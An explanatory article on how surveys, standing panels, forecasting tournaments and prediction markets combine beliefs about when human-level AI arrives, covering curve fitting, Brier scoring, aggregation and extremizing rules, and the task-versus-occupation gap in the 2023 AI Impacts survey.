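# How expert panels and forecasting platforms combine beliefs about AI, and when their figures can be compared

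## What a panel figure is made of

A panel figure is a single date or probability published as the view of a group of people. The best-known panel figures about artificial intelligence (AI) concern when AI systems will match or surpass people at most kinds of work, and how likely such systems are to cause a catastrophe. Research groups produce these figures by questioning AI researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting, or anyone who registers on a forecasting website.

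Several forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive were in circulation in 2026. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio (2026) reported a date of 2042 from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports 2050 for the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and 2047 for its superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy on earlier questions. In July 2026, the public forecasting platform Metaculus listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

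The dates lie up to 22 years apart, partly because different people were answering different questions at different times. In December 2024, AI Impacts respondents estimated when unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the spring of 2026, LEAP's members said when they expected most of the panel to agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, under a definition that leaves out physical work. Wording and timing don't explain the whole gap, though. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that unclear definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI. People with similar training, looking at the same data in the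 same organisation, still reach very different conclusions.

### From one person's belief to a published date

A survey has to turn each respondent's beliefs into numbers. Ines, an invented respondent, is a researcher who thinks machines might be able to do every task within a few years, considers a couple of decades more likely, and can't rule out that it will take much longer.

The usual tool is the cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives the probability that the event has happened by each year. It is written F(t), where t is the number of years from now. It never falls, because an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. Nobody has the whole curve in mind, so surveys ask for a few points on it, which they can do in two ways.

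- In the **fixed-probabilities format** the respondent receives a probability and states a year. "In how many years will there be a 50% chance?"
- In the **fixed-years format** the respondent receives a year and states a probability. "How likely is it within 20 years?"

The 2023 AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), asked about timing in two ways, with three questions per person. A random half of the respondents gave the number of years until they thought a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have occurred. The other half gave probabilities for three fixed horizons, which were 10, 20 and 40 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

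Suppose Ines lands in the first half and answers 5, 17 and 40 years. That fixes three points: F(5) = 10%, F(17) = 50%, F(40) = 90%. To get from points to a curve, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a family of smooth curves that start at zero and climb towards 100%, with one number controlling the shape and another the scale. For Ines a shape of 2 and a scale of 10 years do well:

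F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/10) · e^(−t/10)

At 5, 17 and 40 years the formula gives 9%, 51% and 91%, each within a percentage point of her answer. It also gives probabilities she never stated, such as 26% within 10 years and 59% within 20. If she had been in the half asked about fixed years and had answered from the same belief, she would have said 26%, 59% and 91%, and the fit would have produced the same curve. In theory, then, the format makes no difference. The researchers split respondents at random, so they could check whether real people are that consistent.

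Real answers also need cleaning first. Some people entered a year, such as "2033", instead of a number of years, such as "10", and the researchers converted these. They threw out sets of answers in which the probability fell over time, an error that 196 participants made at least once. Answers of "never" were harder to handle, because a gamma curve always reaches 100% in the end. Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years and found that the exact number made no difference to their results.

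Next comes the combining. Give Ines two invented colleagues: Karl, whose curve has the same shape but a scale of 30 years, and Wen, whose scale is 50. Grace and colleagues took the mean of the individual curves, which amounts to averaging everyone's probability for each year:

| Within | Ines | Karl | Wen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 26% | 4% | 2% | 11% |
| 20 years | 59% | 14% | 6% | 27% |
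| 40 years | 91% | 38% | 19% | 49% |
| 60 years | 98% | 59% | 34% | 64% |

The average curve crosses 50% after about 41 years. If the three answered in 2026, the published date would be 2067.

None of them holds that view, since their own 50% dates are 2043, 2076 and 2110. If the organisers had reported the middle date instead of averaging the curves, the same answers would have given a headline figure of 2076, nine years later.

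### The choices behind a figure

Ines's case involves most of the seven decisions that go into a panel figure. The seven are the event, any condition attached to it, the answer format, the people invited and the people who replied, the dates of fieldwork, the aggregation rule, and the statistic reported.

People can't forecast an event like "human-level AI" until someone specifies which tasks count, whether a machine must be cheaper than a person or only as good, and whether it's enough that a laboratory could build it. AI Impacts told its respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. LEAP's definition requires a commercially available system whose running cost is at most five times that of the equivalent human labour. A system that existed only inside a company could therefore meet AI Impacts' definition but not LEAP's.

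A forecast date is easy to quote without its conditions. For HLMI, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A researcher who expects a war or a long economic collapse leaves that out of her answer, so the date she gives can be earlier than the one she actually expects. LEAP's 2050 has a different kind of condition. It is a conditional median, the middle date assuming the event happens within a stated period, in this case before 2100.

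Some surveys use neither of the two answer formats. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, describes a poll of 103 researchers that the news outlet Cybernews ran in October 2026. Respondents chose a time bracket for AGI, and 22.3% said that it already exists, while another 24.3% expected it within two years. The combined 46.6% is a share of people and can't be read as a probability, because each person picked one bracket and the poll did not record how sure they were.

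The group that replies is usually much smaller than the group invited. For its 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%, according to Portfolio. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580, the number in the title of AI Impacts' notice, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A low response rate does harm only if those who answer differ in opinion from those who don't, which is called non-response bias. As a precaution, the survey used a vague invitation that never mentioned risk, paid people for taking part and sent repeated reminders, according to *FAQ*, Grace's account of its methods. Such measures limit the bias but can't rule it out, since nobody knows what the people who didn't reply would have answered.

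A panel figure also has fieldwork dates, the days on which people answered. AI Impacts published the 2042 date in September 2026, when the answers behind it were more than 18 months old. Even when fieldwork is short, relevant news can break while people are still answering. LEAP's members answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and on 8 May the evaluation group METR added a new Anthropic model to a benchmark that one of the questions was about. The model's result already fell within the range that the median expert and the median superforecaster had predicted for the end of the year.

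Readers most often confuse the last two choices, the aggregation rule and the statistic, in large part because a median can be used for either. The aggregation rule is the formula that combines many answers into one, such as the mean or the median. The statistic is what the publisher then reports from the result. The middle answer in a group is a median over people, and the year when a probability curve crosses 50% is a median over time. Both appear in one LEAP result, in which the median expert gave a 50% probability that, in 2030 or earlier, AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The 80% is part of the event being forecast.

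### Ways of collecting a group's beliefs

A one-off survey puts its questions to a group once, so it can't show whether opinion is changing. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey from 2012–13 that they reposted in 2025, is an early example in this field.

In each round of its survey, AI Impacts writes to a fresh sample of researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. Grace stresses that the questions have stayed almost identical since 2016, which makes the rounds far easier to compare than separate surveys would be. But because the respondents change, a shift in the forecast date may come partly from researchers changing their minds and partly from different people answering.

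A standing panel surveys the same members repeatedly. LEAP surveys its experts, its superforecasters and a sample of the general public every month, with new questions in most rounds and an occasional repeat. When a question is repeated, the organisers can restrict the comparison to matched respondents, people who answered it on both dates, which rules out the possibility that the figure changed because different people answered.

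In a forecasting tournament, participants compete on the same list of questions over a set period, and the organisers score them as outcomes become known. Scoring gives people a reason to be careful, but it does little for forecasts of events decades away, because the scores arrive too late to matter.

Structured discussion lets participants see one another's reasoning before they settle on an answer. In its best-known form, the Delphi method, experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds, read their peers' reasoning, and revise (IDM, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*). In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts went through three such rounds in late 2025. Anonymity reduces the pressure to defer to well-known experts. But the final answers are no longer independent, so agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than the same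 agreement among people who had not seen one another's reasoning.

An open platform such as Metaculus lets anyone who registers submit forecasts and update them at any time. Each question has resolution criteria, the written conditions for declaring that the event has occurred. The platform's figure can change daily, so it means little without the date it was read. A prediction market also runs continuously, but its participants trade contracts that pay out if the event occurs, and observers treat the price as a probability. Traders who stake more money move the price further, whereas a survey normally counts each respondent once.

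### Spread of opinion and sampling error

An average over a thousand people's answers can be very precise even when those people disagree widely. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, for example, 1,321 people estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. Their mean answer was 16.2% and their median was 5%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

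The standard deviation measures how far individual answers typically lie from the mean. Here it is larger than the mean because most people gave low numbers and a minority gave very high ones, which is also why the mean is three times the median.

Sampling error is the uncertainty in an average that comes from asking only some of the people who could have been asked. The usual measure is the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents. For this question that is 23/√1321, or about 0.6 percentage points. If another 1,321 researchers from the same pool had answered, their mean would probably have fallen within a point or so of 16.2%. In 2022 the same question drew only 149 answers with a standard deviation of 22.1 points, giving a standard error of 1.8 points. The sampling error was therefore about two thirds smaller in 2023, though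 the researchers disagreed about as much as before. Grace and colleagues give the same warning about their chart of HLMI forecasts, where the band around the 2023 average is narrower than the 2022 one because more people replied, not because their predictions had converged.

The standard error is also calculated as if those who replied were a random draw from the pool, so it leaves out non-response bias. It doesn't measure the effect of a different question wording or show whether the average is right.

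The range around a panel's date is also wide because each respondent is unsure. Ines's own curve reaches 25% at about 10 years and 75% at about 27. The average of her curve and her two colleagues' curves reaches those levels at about 19 and 83 years, a range that combines each person's uncertainty with the disagreement among them. Grace and colleagues give ranges of this kind around their dates for individual milestones, and note that these show the uncertainty participants expressed, not the uncertainty of the estimate. More respondents would not narrow such a range. If a thousand more people joined the invented panel, split evenly among the three views, the standard error would fall to almost nothing, but the range would still run from 19 to 83 years.

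## The forecasting tournament of 2011–2015 and its tests of ways to combine forecasts

Averaging the curves of the three invented researchers gave a headline date of 2067, and taking their middle date gave 2076. Their answers don't show which rule is better. Testing the rules requires forecasts of many events whose outcomes later become known.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research arm of the US intelligence community, sponsored a forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. Five university-based groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for world events (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Each group recruited its own forecasters and chose its own way of combining their answers. The Good Judgment Project, run by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won.

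One early question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the questions were generally about events more than a month but less than a year away, and that the organisers picked ones for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that 482 questions resolved over four seasons and that the median question stayed open for 82 days.

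The forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree who had taken about two hours of psychological and political tests. Most were American men, and their average age was 36. In the first year the project paid them $150 for taking part, regardless of accuracy. It randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone while seeing what others had forecast, to work in teams, or to trade in a prediction market. Some also received about 45 minutes of training. Because the assignment was random, differences in accuracy between these groups probably come from the method rather than the people.

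### Scoring a probability

The tournament used the Brier score. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it is

score = 2(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who says 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50% scores 0.5 either way. The project averaged each person's scores over days and questions.

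The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Take a forecaster who believes 70% and is wondering what number q to report. Her expected score is

0.7 · 2(1 − q)² + 0.3 · 2q² = 2(q − 0.7)² + 0.42

Only the first term depends on her report, and it is zero when q is 70%. If she exaggerates to 90%, her expected score worsens from 0.42 to 0.50, and at 100% it is 0.60. Simpler rules don't always make the honest report the best one. If the organisers penalised her by the absolute difference between q and the outcome, her expected penalty would be 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest when she reports 100%.

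A score on a single question is still weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. In September 2011 the project asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. Its best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered the figure as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Although their reasoning had been sensible, trained teams averaged 1.44 on that question, worse than untrained people working alone, who averaged 1.31.

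Luck matters less over many questions, so the project used scores from the whole first year to identify its best forecasters. It took the top five from each of twelve experimental groups, about 2% of the field, and called them superforecasters. It then put them in five teams of twelve. Mellers and colleagues found no sign that their scores slipped back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if the forecasters had merely been lucky. On questions open for at least a month, superforecasters' first-week forecasts scored 0.25 on average, against 0.40 for ordinary teams with training. In the last week the scores were 0.07 and 0.16.

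The superforecasters also worked harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question where ordinary teams made 1.6, and they helped one another. Their lead therefore reflects the conditions they worked in as well as how they were selected. In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) criticise the ordinary Brier score because it counts only the days after a person's first forecast, so people can improve their scores by waiting for more news. They prefer a version that penalises late errors more heavily. Superforecasters scored better under this version than under the other rules, but the benefits of training and teamwork became doubtful.

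### The combining rules on five forecasts

Suppose five people give an event probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%.

The mean, which is the sum of the probabilities divided by their number, is 21.4%. High answers dominate it when most answers are low. Here, the 60% answer contributes 12 of the 21.4 percentage points, and the 2% answer contributes 0.4.

The median is the middle answer, 10%. It doesn't change when the extreme answers move, as long as each stays on the same side of it.

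The geometric mean of odds works on ratios. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5 and 2% to odds of about 0.02. With n people, the analyst multiplies their odds together and takes the nth root:

combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

The same calculation is easier to do by averaging everyone's log-odds and converting the result back to a probability. For the five forecasts, the average log-odds are −1.895, which gives odds of 0.150 and a probability of 13.1%.

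Extremizing moves a combined probability p further from 50%. The usual formula is

extremized p = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

which amounts to multiplying the log-odds by a. A factor a of 1 changes nothing, and a factor below 1 pulls the figure towards 50%. With a factor of 1.5, the average log-odds of −1.895 become −2.843, or 5.5%. The table shows how the rules respond when one person changes an answer.

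| Rule | Original five | 2% becomes 0.02% | 60% becomes 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21.4% | 21.0% | 28.4% |
| Median | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 13.1% | 5.6% | 20.0% |
| The same, extremized by 1.5 | 5.5% | 1.4% | 11.1% |

One very confident sceptic more than halves the geometric mean of odds but barely changes the arithmetic mean. An answer of exactly 0% would make the geometric mean 0% whatever the other four forecasters said, unless one of them said 100%, in which case the formula is undefined. Analysts therefore have to replace or drop answers of 0% or 100% before they use the formula.

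Another drawback of averaging log-odds is that the resulting probabilities may not add up to 100% when they should. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging the log-odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Averaging the probabilities themselves gives each event a third. The same problem can arise when a panel spreads its probability over several periods in which AI might reach some milestone.

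Weights let some answers count for more than others. If person i has weight wᵢ and forecast pᵢ, the weighted mean is

(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

A forecaster's weight can reflect past accuracy. In the tournament's last season, the Good Judgment Project gave the most accurate forecaster about 16 times the weight of a median one in ordinary teams, and about 13 times in superforecaster teams. If one of the five invented forecasters has a weight of 13 and the others have a weight of 1, the combined figure is 9.8% when the heavy weight belongs to the person who said 5%, and 48.6% when it belongs to the person who said 60%.

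A weight can also reflect how recent a forecast is. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, multiplied each forecast's weight by 0.6 for every day that passed, so a two-day-old forecast had 0.36 times the weight of a new one. If the 60% forecast were new and the other four were two days old, the weighted mean would be 31.5%. Other versions of the project's method used only the most recent fraction of the forecasts on a question.

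### When extremizing is right, and when it isn't

A published probability can reasonably be more extreme than the average of people's forecasts. For example, three people can each be right to say 70% when their combined evidence supports 92.7%.

Suppose all three start at 50%, which is odds of 1. Each then sees a separate piece of evidence that is 7/3 times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. Each person's odds rise to 7/3, which is 70%. Someone who saw all three pieces would multiply the odds three times:

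1 × 7/3 × 7/3 × 7/3 ≈ 12.7

That is a probability of 92.7%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 70%, because they average the conclusions instead of adding up the evidence. The factor that recovers 92.7% is 3, the number of independent pieces of evidence.

None of the three has made a mistake. As Baron and colleagues explain, a sensible forecaster makes a less extreme forecast because she knows that others have information she lacks. This suits an individual forecast, but the group has more information than any of its members. Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove more generally that a weighted average of differing forecasts is not consistent with any set of information about the outcome, even when each individual forecast is.

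If all three had instead based their forecasts on the same news story, there would be only one piece of evidence to count, so 70% would be correct and the factor should be 1. If the analyst still used 3 and published 92.7%, the expected Brier score would be 0.52, which is worse than the 0.50 that anyone can get by saying 50%.

If two people shared a piece of evidence and the third had a different one, the right answer would be 84.5% and the right factor 2. In all three cases the analyst receives the same three forecasts of 70%. The analyst can't work out the right factor from these forecasts alone, because it depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Even knowing what they read wouldn't be enough. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) notes that people studying the same article may use different parts of it.

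A second reason for extremizing, given by Baron and colleagues, is that random errors near the ends of the scale pull the mean towards 50%. If the best available probability is 90%, a careless answer can be too high by at most 10 points but too low by as much as 90. If errors in the two directions are equally common, they don't change the median, so the median should need less correction than the mean.

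The standard formula also assumes that people start at 50%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes the more exact procedure as pushing the average away from the prior probability, which is the probability people would give before seeing their evidence. When the prior is not 50%, the standard formula can move the average in the wrong direction. If the three people had started at 10%, the same evidence would have raised each of their forecasts to 20.6%, and all of it together would justify 58.5%. The standard formula with a factor of 3 would lower their 20.6% to 1.7%.

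### What the rules gained on real questions

Baron and colleagues tested extremizing on 80 two-outcome questions from the tournament's first year. Forecasters had rated their own expertise on each question, and the researchers used these ratings to split them into a more expert and a less expert half. For each half, they searched for the extremizing factor that gave the best Brier score.

| Forecasters and rule | Best factor | Score before | Score after |
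|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits their explanation. People who thought they knew less needed more correction, presumably because they had held back more, and the median needed less correction than the mean. But the gains, from 9% to 29%, are too favourable because the researchers chose each factor on the same questions they used to measure the improvement. They also left out a question that seemed misleading, on which the crowd's mean fell on the wrong side of 50% and extremizing would have made the forecast worse.

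Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) combined forecasts using log-odds in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*. Their rule has only one adjustable number, which limits the risk of fitting it to chance patterns in the data. It was more accurate than several widely used rules on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts.

The tournament's last season offers a stricter test, because the Good Judgment Project set its weights and extremizing factors using the first three seasons and then applied them to 136 new questions. Its full method combined recency, weights for individual forecasters and extremizing. Atanasov and colleagues report that, compared with a simple mean, this method lowered the score from 0.228 to 0.203 for ordinary teams (about 11%) and from 0.166 to 0.156 for superforecaster teams (about 6%). Extremizing accounted for only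 part of these gains. The factors were also much smaller than Baron's, at 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters. One likely reason is that teammates shared information, which leaves less for extremizing to recover.

Choosing the forecasters mattered more than choosing the formula. The plain mean of 139 superforecasters' forecasts scored 0.166, much better than the full method applied to the forecasts of 430 other people.

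Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds also gave almost the same superforecaster scores, 0.156 and 0.157. The choice of questions probably partly explains this. The two averages nearly coincide when forecasts lie in the middle of the scale. For example, forecasts of 15%, 20%, 25%, 35% and 40% give 27.0% when averaged as probabilities and 25.9% when averaged as log-odds. Answers about AI catastrophe often run from well under 1% to above 50%. The two methods can differ by a large multiple across that range, so the tournament gives little guidance on which to use for such questions.

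### Polls against prediction markets

In a prediction market, the price serves as the group's probability. Nobody has to choose how much weight to give each trader's past accuracy, because traders who do well accumulate money, which gives them more influence on later prices.

The 2017 paper *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports the first large experiment to compare prediction markets with polls in which people state probabilities and receive Brier scores. More than 2,400 participants, randomly assigned to a market or a poll, forecast 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. However, polls of people working in teams were more accurate than the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with better records, and extremized the result.

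Pavel Atanasov, who worked on the experiment, said in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that the polls made 10–20% fewer errors than the markets. He added that thousands of traders using real money might do better than the hundreds who had used play money.

The design of the market also matters. In the 2017 experiment people could trade only with one another, so there was little trading when few were interested. In another design, an automated market maker always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. Atanasov and colleagues compared the two designs on 147 questions, again with random assignment, and the automated design scored 0.211 against 0.245. In the final season they compared the automated design with team polls and found no statistically significant difference. Among superforecasters, many of whom had chosen which system to join, the polls scored 0.156 and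 the market 0.173. Extremizing the market's prices by 1.32 would have given it a score of 0.161.

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* that combining market prices with people's stated beliefs was significantly more accurate than using prices alone.

For long-range questions, the timing of these differences is more informative than their average size. In the 2017 experiment, the polls' lead was greatest at the start of questions that stayed open for a long time. Traders may not want to commit money to a contract that pays out months from now when others will settle sooner. They have even less reason to trade a contract on an event decades away.

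### Cooke's method: test questions with known answers

The tournament's accuracy weights can't be calculated until outcomes are known. The classical method, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991, avoids this wait by testing experts on other questions from their field. The analyst already knows the answers to these questions or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them when they respond.

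For each test question, an expert typically gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall below a well-calibrated expert's lowest value about once, in each of the two middle ranges about nine times, and above her highest value about once.

The analyst then calculates the expert's calibration score, which is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. An expert with counts of 2, 9, 8 and 1 scores about 0.83. One with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, whose ranges were far too narrow, scores about 0.0001. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can stay calibrated by being vague. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, so the second expert here would have almost no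 influence on the final answer. The analyst can also set the weight to zero for experts whose calibration score falls below a threshold.

The analyst applies these weights to the target question, assuming that experts who judge their uncertainty well on the test will do so again. This assumption is easiest to defend when the test questions closely resemble the target. For example, how well an engineer estimates known failure rates may be a fair guide to how well she estimates an unknown one. It's harder to say which questions with known answers resemble a question about the arrival of human-level AI.

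In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) sort the ways of identifying good forecasters into five groups, listed roughly from most to least strongly related to skill. Measures based on scored forecasts come first, and measures of expertise, in which they include knowledge tests and Cooke's method, come last. This gives some reason for caution, but the ranking applies to the whole expertise group, which also includes education and job titles, and not to Cooke's method specifically.

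They also describe scoring people by how close their forecasts are to the group's consensus, which doesn't require knowing the outcomes. On AI questions, this method would give a low score to a lone dissenter who turned out to be right.

### No scored record for human-level AI

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) distinguish combining methods that work on any set of forecasts, such as simple averaging, from customised methods that need data on past performance, such as fitted accuracy weights and extremizing factors. Atanasov found that about twenty scored questions per person were enough to produce useful weights. To identify the top 2% of forecasters, he and Himmelstein recommend using thousands of forecasters and at least 100 questions that resolve within nine months.

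Forecasts of human-level AI can't supply such data, because the event happens at most once and nobody has yet scored a forecast of it. Panels can score their members on AI questions that resolve within a year, such as benchmark results. But nobody has tested whether people who do well on these questions are also better at forecasting events decades away, and even the superforecasters scored much worse in a question's first week than in its last.

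Records of long-range forecasts are rare in any field. *Long range subjective probability* draws on questions that Tetlock put to specialists in 1988 and 1997, which became fully resolvable only in 2022. The researchers chose questions about national borders and the possession of nuclear weapons because these change slowly and have known causes. AI differs in that it might change quickly, for reasons still in dispute.

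Extremizing AI forecasts would raise two further problems. AI researchers see many of the same papers and benchmark results, so their evidence overlaps by an unknown amount. Extremizing also pushes forecasts away from 50%, which is an arbitrary starting point for a question such as whether machines will do every task by 2040.

Extremizing an average curve does not change the date at which it reaches 50%, because 50% has log-odds of zero. With a factor of 1.5, the invented panel's headline date would still be 2067, but its 11% chance within 10 years would fall to 4% and its 64% chance within 60 years would rise to 70%. If a panel publishes a single probability instead of a curve, extremizing changes that figure unless it is 50%. If the five invented forecasts, with their mean of 21.4%, were about an AI catastrophe, the factor fitted to superforecaster teams would give 15.2% and Baron's factor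 for the less expert forecasters would give 1.8%. There are no scored forecasts of AI catastrophe that could be used to choose between the two factors.

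## The 2023 survey of AI researchers: all tasks by 2047, all occupations by 2116

Nobody can yet check a forecast of human-level AI against the outcome, but researchers can ask comparable people about the same event in different words and see whether the answers agree. In October 2023, AI Impacts did this with random groups drawn from the same pool of AI researchers. One group gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, while another gave them a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation by 2116.

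### How the survey assigned its questions

The 2,778 respondents had all published in 2022 at one of five AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. To keep the survey short, Grace and colleagues gave each person a random selection of the questions. They estimate that the median response time was 16 minutes. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some participants were asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labour (FAOL). More people received the HLMI question because the researchers assigned more participants to questions that they considered more important or that would gain more from a large sample.

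A separate random draw decided whether a participant stated years or probabilities, and everyone kept the same format throughout.

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | machines could do each occupation "better and more cheaply" than people, if someone built them |
| Assumption about science | It continues "without major negative disruption" | None |
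| Lead-in | None about occupations | Timing of four named occupations, then of one that the respondent expects to be among the last |
| Horizons in the fixed-years format | 10, 20 and 40 years | 10, 20 and 50 years |
| Answers analysed | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

Both groups had to ignore adoption, as well as anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The horizons differ because of a mistake in an earlier round, which the researchers kept so that the rounds would match.

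### Why the two dates should have been close

An occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, as Grace and colleagues point out. The FAOL definition even uses the words "the task" for an occupation. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, or must at least be close. On the strict version of this argument, full automation of labour can't come later than HLMI, so for any year t

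P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

The reverse doesn't have to hold, because some tasks may not belong to any occupation.

The researchers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups' averages should follow the same rule, apart from sampling error. The HLMI group's average probability reached 50% in 2047, so the FAOL group's average for that year should have been at least 50%. Adamczewski (2024) recalculated the curves by the original method in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and his FAOL curve reaches only 20% in 2051, which puts the FAOL group's average for 2047 below 20%.

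The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 50% dates were also more than sixty years apart in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. The two groups also differed about the nearer future. Counting from 2023, the FAOL group's 10% date was 3.5 times as far away as the HLMI group's, and its 50% date was 3.9 times as far.

### Possible explanations

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what explains the gap. They note that the questions differ in two ways besides their definitions, and that respondents may have seen tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the argument above assumes.

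Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue undisrupted, so only the FAOL forecasts could allow for a war or an economic collapse. A rough calculation shows how much disruption this explanation needs. Let d be the probability of a major disruption before 2047, and suppose that any such disruption would rule out full automation by then. If the probability without a disruption is at least 50%, as the HLMI answers imply, then

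P(FAOL by 2047) ≥ (1 − d) × 50%

For the left side to be below 20%, d must be above 60%. If some disruptions would leave full automation possible by 2047, d must be even higher.

The survey did not ask respondents how likely they thought a disruption was, but their other answers make it doubtful that they thought one was likely. The questions about single occupations did not include the assumption about science either, yet Adamczewski reports that people answering in probabilities gave the job of retail salesperson a median 50% chance of being automatable by 2043 and 90% by 2073. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a high chance of a disruption that stops automation, although automating retail sales may need less new science than automating many other jobs.

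The questions leading up to FAOL may have mattered more. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and estimated when that would happen. The most common choices were computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers) and jobs in the life, physical and social sciences (77). Full automation can't come before the last occupation is automated, so people who had just thought about a very hard case had a reason to give a late date, whereas the HLMI group had not been prompted to think about one.

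This can't be the whole explanation, because the forecasts were already inconsistent before the survey asked respondents for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Their average forecasts for surgeons and AI researchers were later than the one for HLMI, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do both jobs.

The January 2024 preprint contains two further suggestions that the October 2025 journal version omits. Grace and colleagues thought, from their experience of testing the questions, that people might associate occupations, but not tasks, with physical work. They also thought that some people might take FAOL to require employers to adopt the machines, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

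Physical work could explain the late date for surgeons, but it probably doesn't explain the one for AI researchers. Respondents expected AI to be able to do a machine learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference within 19 years. Yet they expected the AI researcher's job to be automated later than HLMI, which they expected in 24 years. Perhaps they think a job involves more than its main tasks. Producing one acceptable paper is also easier than doing the whole job better and more cheaply than a person. The adoption reading would fit all of these results, but no question in the survey tests it.

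Random assignment rules out different kinds of people answering as the cause of the gap. It shows that replacing one set of wording, assumptions and lead-in questions with the other moved the average date by about 70 years. But these three things changed together, so their effects can't be separated. Separating them would take eight versions of the question, one for each combination. Even then, the researchers would have to ask people what they had in mind to find out whether they were thinking of adoption.

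### The same question in two answer formats

The effect of answer format is easier to isolate because everyone in the HLMI group read the same definition and the same assumption about science, and only the format differed.

Respondents who stated probabilities gave later forecasts for HLMI than those who stated years, although in theory a person should describe the same curve in either format, as the invented researcher Ines does. Grace and colleagues fitted and averaged the curves for each half of the HLMI group separately. The average curve for the 875 people who stated years reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040. For the 837 who stated probabilities, it reached 50% after 34 years, in 2057. The published 2047 combines the two groups.

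The discrepancy appears in the raw answers too, so the curve fitting didn't create it. Adamczewski gives the median answer to each question:

| What respondents stated | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
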